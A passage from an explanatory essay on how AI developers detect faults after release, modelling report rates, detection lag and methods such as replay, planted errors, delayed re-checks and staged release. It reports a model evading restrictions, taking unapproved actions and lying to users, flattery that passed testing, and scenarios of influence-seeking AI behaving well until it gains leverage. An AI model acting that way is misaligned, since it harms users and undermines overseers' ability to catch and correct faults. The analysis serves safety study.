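Outsiders also lack access to the models' full written reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model was unsure.

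Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They compared the ranking of 11 of these models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects serious situations, or because Petri's overall score depends mostly on common failings. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

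They warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

An outside group could carry out the first four steps of deployment simulation using public conversations. It would need the developer for the fifth step, because only the developer can measure how often the released model misbehaves in private conversations.

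OpenAI has continued to use the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations about GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's published safety account came from replay. The new model got around restrictions, took actions users had not approved and sometimes lied to them, all far more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI acknowledged that the rates were higher than in previous deployments but said the absolute number of cases remained low.

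## When detection after release comes too late

If a fault gets past every check before release, including a replay of old conversations, the developer depends on users to report it. A short calculation gives an estimate of how many people the fault reaches before anyone reports it.

Suppose people use a system *N* times a day and a fault affects a share *p* of those uses. Each affected person has a probability *d* of recognising the fault and reporting it, so the developer receives *Npd* reports a day on average. If someone able to act accepts that there is a fault only after *k* reports, the expected detection lag is

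*k* / (*Npd*) days.

The fault affects *Np* people on each of those days. By the time of the alarm, it has therefore affected about

*Np* × *k* / (*Npd*) = *k*/*d* people.

*N* and *p* cancel out because a busier service or a more common fault reaches people faster but also produces reports faster. The table shows this for *k* = 50.

| Probability *d* | People affected per day | Wait for 50 reports | People affected by then |
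|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 days | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Half a day | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years | 5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 days | 5 million |

Changing *N*, *p* or *d* changes the wait, but only *d* also changes the number of people affected. The calculation assumes steady rates, independent reports and no false alarms, and it counts each affected use as a different person. Reports often aren't independent, because thousands of people can go looking for the same fault after seeing one widely shared screenshot. Such sharing may have helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's flattery within about three days.

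False alarms make things worse, because a fault that adds one complaint a day could go unnoticed in the usual variation and continue indefinitely. If the harm takes *L* days to become visible, or the developer needs *L* days to correct the fault, another *NpL* people are affected, and this number does depend on the size of the service.

### How many affected people report a fault

The probability *d* is the chance *r* that an affected person recognises the fault, multiplied by the chance *s* that someone who recognises it reports it. There seems to be no good measurement of *d* for a chatbot in ordinary use.

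*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or about one in 600. This rate isn't *d*, because many sessions probably contained no fault and people also dislike correct answers that are too long. As a rough guide to scale, if one session in ten had contained a fault and every dislike had come from one of those sessions, *d* would have been about 1.6 per cent.

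Developers can find more signs of trouble by reading the conversations. The same sample contained 199 complaints typed into the chat, three times the number of dislikes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of the coding assistant Cider Chat expressed satisfaction or frustration in their messages much more often than they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reading conversations has the same effect as a higher *s*, but it can't reveal a fault that the user never noticed, so *d* can't exceed *r* however easy a company makes reporting.

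Drug side effects are a comparable case, since health services have long collected voluntary reports of them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 per cent of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. At that rate, 50 reports would mean 1,250 cases. Doctors can hardly overlook such a severe reaction, so the low figure probably reflects a low *s*. For drug reactions in general, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that 5 to 10 per cent are reported.

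### When users can't judge the answer

With AI, *r* is the more worrying number. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues gave 177 learners a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and sometimes made errors they had planted. The learners also had a textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting errors and a small bonus for using it. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release about the study, the learners had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who didn't.

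Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners often know too little to notice a conflict. If 15 per cent of the people affected by a fault in a real product reported it (*d* = 0.15), the fault would reach only about 330 people before the fiftieth report. But these learners were told to report errors and had a reason to look for them, so ordinary users probably report far fewer.

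People with relevant skills miss errors too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote Python code. The code sometimes contained defects, only some of which made the checks fail. Participants readily identified those but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose these defects, or saw evidence of them and misread it.

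Good performance can also lower *r*. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said they checked the system's work at first but stopped after seeing that it did a good job. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that people may check least when a system rarely fails.

Medical advice is a harder case, because people often ask about things they can't verify. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Two Hausa speakers graded the 128 answers from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful. Five small models that can run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75.

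Gabriel and colleagues argue that users without clinical knowledge are the most likely to ask and the least likely to catch a fluent wrong answer. This is plausible, but they tested models, not users. In an older study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI responses about as highly as doctors' responses.

These studies are small, and none followed the same users as their AI systems improved. The claim that *r* falls as AI output exceeds users' abilities is therefore an inference, mainly from the difference between visible and silent errors. The inference is reasonable because a person who can't solve a problem often can't check the solution either.

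If people report a smaller share of faults on harder tasks, reports can become rarer while faults become more common. Suppose a service has a million uses a day, a fault affects one use in 1,000, and one affected person in 1,000 reports it. The developer gets one report a day. The service then takes on harder tasks, where faults affect five uses in 1,000 but only one affected person in 50,000 reports them. The developer now gets one report every ten days, even though there are five times as many faults.

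When few of the people affected by a fault would report it, an absence of reports is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a release contains a fault that has affected 10,000 people so far. If one affected person in 1,000 would report it, the developer should expect ten reports, and receiving none almost rules the fault out. If only one in 100,000 would report it, there is a 90 per cent chance of receiving no reports even if the fault is present, so their absence should lower the developer's estimate only from 50 to about 47.5 per cent.

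A large user base offers some protection because it includes experts. Even if only one affected person in 10,000 can recognise a fault, that person may send a report good enough to act on. If the developer acts on the first such report (*k* = 1), the fault affects about 10,000 people on average, compared with 500,000 if the developer waits for 50. Developers can reduce the harm by taking detailed reports seriously, as Anthropic eventually did with the examples its staff could reproduce. This works only if experts use the system for the tasks on which it fails.

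### What makes late detection serious

Late detection matters more when nobody can undo the harm. A fault that only produces silly metaphors can reach five million people without doing much damage. A rollback protects future users but doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment. If one affected person in 1,000 suffers permanent harm, a fault that reaches 50,000 people before it is detected permanently harms about 50, and one that reaches 5 million harms about 5,000. People may be more likely to report serious harm, but only if they are able to and connect it with the AI.

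Detection can also come too late because other people have already relied on the output. When a judge bases an order on an invented case, withdrawing the brief doesn't cancel the order. When a second doctor copies a false diagnosis into a referral, someone has to find and correct both records. The longer the error goes unnoticed, the more copies there are, and the people who made them may not know the original was wrong.

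A fault may also remain after the evidence needed to recognise it is gone, as when the audio behind a medical note has been deleted. Horizon, the accounting software of Britain's Post Office, is an older example, though it wasn't an AI system. Bajaj recounts that false discrepancies in its accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. The checks on those accounts assumed the software's figures were correct, so they couldn't show that it was wrong. A clinic that treats an AI scribe's note as the record of what a patient said could have the same problem.

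Finally, a developer may release the next model before finding the cause of an error, which is how the creature words got into GPT-5.5.

### The case for learning from release

Despite these dangers, the argument for releasing systems and learning from their failures is strong. Developers can test only for problems they have thought of, and a few hundred employees can't reproduce everything that millions of people will ask. Holding a model back for another six months gives developers time to run more tests, but they still won't know which ones they have forgotten. The delay may even make things worse, because they will find the missing tests later, when the systems are more capable and people rely on them more.

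OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that a developer should release a system to a few people, monitor it closely, withdraw it when something goes wrong, and turn each failure into a test for every later version. It says that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI's account of its own process is a good example of how this method should work. In 2026 the company paused internal use of a long-running model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests and safeguards.

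Users can also supply information that automated checks lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), an AI model planted errors in good answers and wrote the kind of feedback a user might give. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers. The smaller model fixed 77.9 per cent of the errors with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it. The larger one fixed 95.6 per cent with feedback and 86.3 per cent without it.

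An AI judge was poor at recognising some of these improvements. When the larger model had fixed the error only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer to the uncorrected one in just 54.6 per cent of cases. A company that relied on such a judge might conclude that its users' complaints were useless. However, the simulated feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it was more reliable than a real complaint. It also assumed that the user had noticed the error, which is the step most likely to fail as tasks get harder.

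### Hidden problems and failures nobody survives

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth accepts that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that a catastrophe from AI would therefore most likely come from a problem that this process can't handle.

Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers stop displaying the messages, and the software fails silently. He thinks training on human approval similarly removes errors that people notice and keeps those they overlook, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything.

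*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety research done by AI. Because training rewards work that looks correct to human judges, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't spot. An AI may also make mistakes unlike those human researchers make, and reviewers have little practice finding them.

Correcting faults after users report them can have a similar effect, even without further training. A system might have 100 faults, each affecting 1,000 people a day. For 50 of these faults, one affected person in 1,000 reports the problem, and for the other 50, one in a million does. The developer gets about 50 reports a day, nearly all about the first group, and repairs the faults in that group. Reports then fall by 99.9 per cent, to one every 20 days, although half the faults remain.

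Wentworth's other examples concern questions nobody thinks to ask. A person might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator and get one that works, without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. By the time someone discovers that it can, the plans have spread widely. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to become clear, and no short laboratory test could have shown it. Such a delay means a large *L* in the formula above. If a product affects 10,000 new people a day and the harm takes ten years to appear, it reaches about 36 million people before the first useful report.

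Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that society might lose the ability to correct its mistakes. In one, AI systems become very good at improving what people can measure, such as reported crime rates, at the expense of what they can't, such as actual safety. People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, because the measures they rely on would still look good.

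In Christiano's other scenario, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them get it. He expects occasional failures along the way but warns that people may not respond strongly to them. If people deal with the small failures efficiently, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them. Eventually, many systems could fail together when society depends on them too heavily to recover. Earlier failures would help only if they had revealed the danger in time.

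Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, doubts that the hidden problems make failure certain. He considers whether careful researchers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it by trial and error. He guesses their chances of avoiding a sudden jump in ability, deception, and confusion about the goal, then multiplies the three to get about an 11 per cent chance of success. He calls this thinking out loud, and the multiplication treats the dangers as independent. So he agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail, and disagrees only about whether anyone can know that in advance.

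A comment under Harms's essay, apparently by Wentworth, says that market feedback can work if a "nontrivial fraction" of consumers can recognise problems. Much of the dispute depends on this condition, which in the terms used here means that *r* has to be high enough.

### Which of these conditions hold now

Some of Wentworth's conditions already hold in a mild form. GPT-4o's training rewarded user approval and its flattery passed the A/B test, but the flattery was obvious to many users soon after release. Developers have also repeatedly failed to ask the right question before release. They had no release tests for flattery, creature words or stray Thai characters. In each case they could write a test once somebody had noticed the problem, and could still withdraw the faulty version.

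The evidence for deception is weaker. Models can recognise many standard tests, but none of the cases in the earlier sections shows a model passing its evaluation by deliberately hiding a fault. These cases also reveal little about slow harm, because a fault that takes ten years to become visible couldn't appear among cases from 2023 to 2026.

Society survived all of these faults, although some of the consequences for individuals were permanent. Affable lost its lawsuit, and families allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths. None of the faults closely resembles the failure Christiano describes, in which many systems fail at once. The record therefore supports learning from release when users can see a fault and a rollback can end the harm. It can't show that the same method would work for faults without those properties, because it contains only faults that people found and survived.

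### Planted errors

Instead of waiting for *k* reports, developers and institutions can insert errors into the material that reviewers check and count how many they catch. This measures *r* for those reviewers before a real fault does any harm. It would be especially useful for AI agents, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

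In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether 12 experts rating teaching videos with an AI's help would notice errors in its scores. They changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and asked the experts how far they agreed with each score. Between a planted error and a correct score, the experts' agreement ratings would favour the correct one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many errors could still get through, and the result is based on only 26 usable planted errors.

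Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 per cent, and also find 20 real ones. There were then probably about 25 real errors, and the reviewers missed about five. This assumes that real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of real errors, there were about 50, and they missed about 30.

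That assumption is the main weakness of the method. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that experts couldn't verify from the video. A fair test required this, but it left out the kind of error most likely to go unnoticed. Testers can also plant only the errors they think of. Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, or work harder when they know they are being tested.

Planting errors takes a modest amount of work, mostly writing and reviewing them, but someone has to remove every one afterwards. A hospital should plant them in copies of notes, because a false allergy left in a real record could kill someone.

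### Delayed re-checks of random samples

A delayed re-check can find faults that users didn't recognise. Some weeks after people have accepted an AI system's output, experts take a random sample and examine it slowly against the original sources and later events. For example, a doctor could compare an AI-written note with the recording of the appointment and the patient's later test results. The delay helps because a wrong diagnosis or a failed program may be much easier to recognise by then.

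If a fault affects one output in 1,000 and the experts always recognise it, a sample of 3,000 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Checking them at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours of expert time. If the experts recognise only half of the faulty outputs, they need a sample of 6,000 for the same chance of finding the fault. In a service with a million uses a day, waiting 30 days before the check lets the fault reach 30,000 people. Waiting for 50 user reports instead would let it reach 5 million if *d* is one in 100,000.

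The method becomes impractical for rare faults. If a fault appears in one output in a million, the experts would need to check three million outputs, which would take a million hours. Sampling risky tasks more heavily would reduce the work, as it would for replay. Re-checks also fail when nobody has kept the source, when the harm takes longer to appear than the experts wait, or when the experts can't judge the output any better than the users could.

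Medical researchers already make a similar comparison. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the side effects people reported voluntarily with those found in a study that actively looked for them, adjusting for the number of doses. An AI developer could estimate *d* in the same way. If re-checks suggest that a fault affected 100,000 people and 20 of them reported it, *d* is one in 5,000. At that rate, a fault could affect thousands of people in a week without anyone reporting it.

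Using AI to do the checking would be cheaper, but it may miss what matters to people. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to identify answers that users had reacted to negatively. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, caught only 61.5 per cent of them. Many of those answers were merely wordy or insensitive, so the result is weaker evidence about factual errors. A developer could plant known factual errors in the sample to measure how many a checker, human or AI, catches.

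### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. The first formula shows that this often doesn't limit the number of people a fault reaches. If the developer waits for the same number of reports from the same kind of user, the fault still affects *k*/*d* people, and with 1 per cent of the users, those reports take 100 times as long to arrive.

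In practice the developer won't wait that long. Suppose again that the service has a million uses a day, a fault affects one use in 1,000, and one affected person in 1,000 reports it. In a two-week trial on 1 per cent of the traffic, the fault would affect about 140 people, and there is an 87 per cent chance that none of them would report it. If no one did, the developer would release the faulty version to everyone.

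A staged release works much better if the first users are more likely to recognise a fault. If they are trained testers who report one in ten of the faults they encounter, the developer gets about one report a day. Such reports are more reliable, so five might be enough to alert the developer, and by then the fault would have affected only about 50 people. A small release also limits the damage during the repair. If the repair takes ten days, the fault reaches another 100 people in a 1 per cent trial, compared with 10,000 after a full release.

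A trial delays the launch and requires close attention to the participants, who bear the risk for everyone else. It can still miss problems if they use the system differently from later users or have a different version, as some Anthropic staff did with Claude Code. It also can't reveal harm that appears only after it ends, and a developer under pressure to launch may end it early if no problems appear in the first two weeks.
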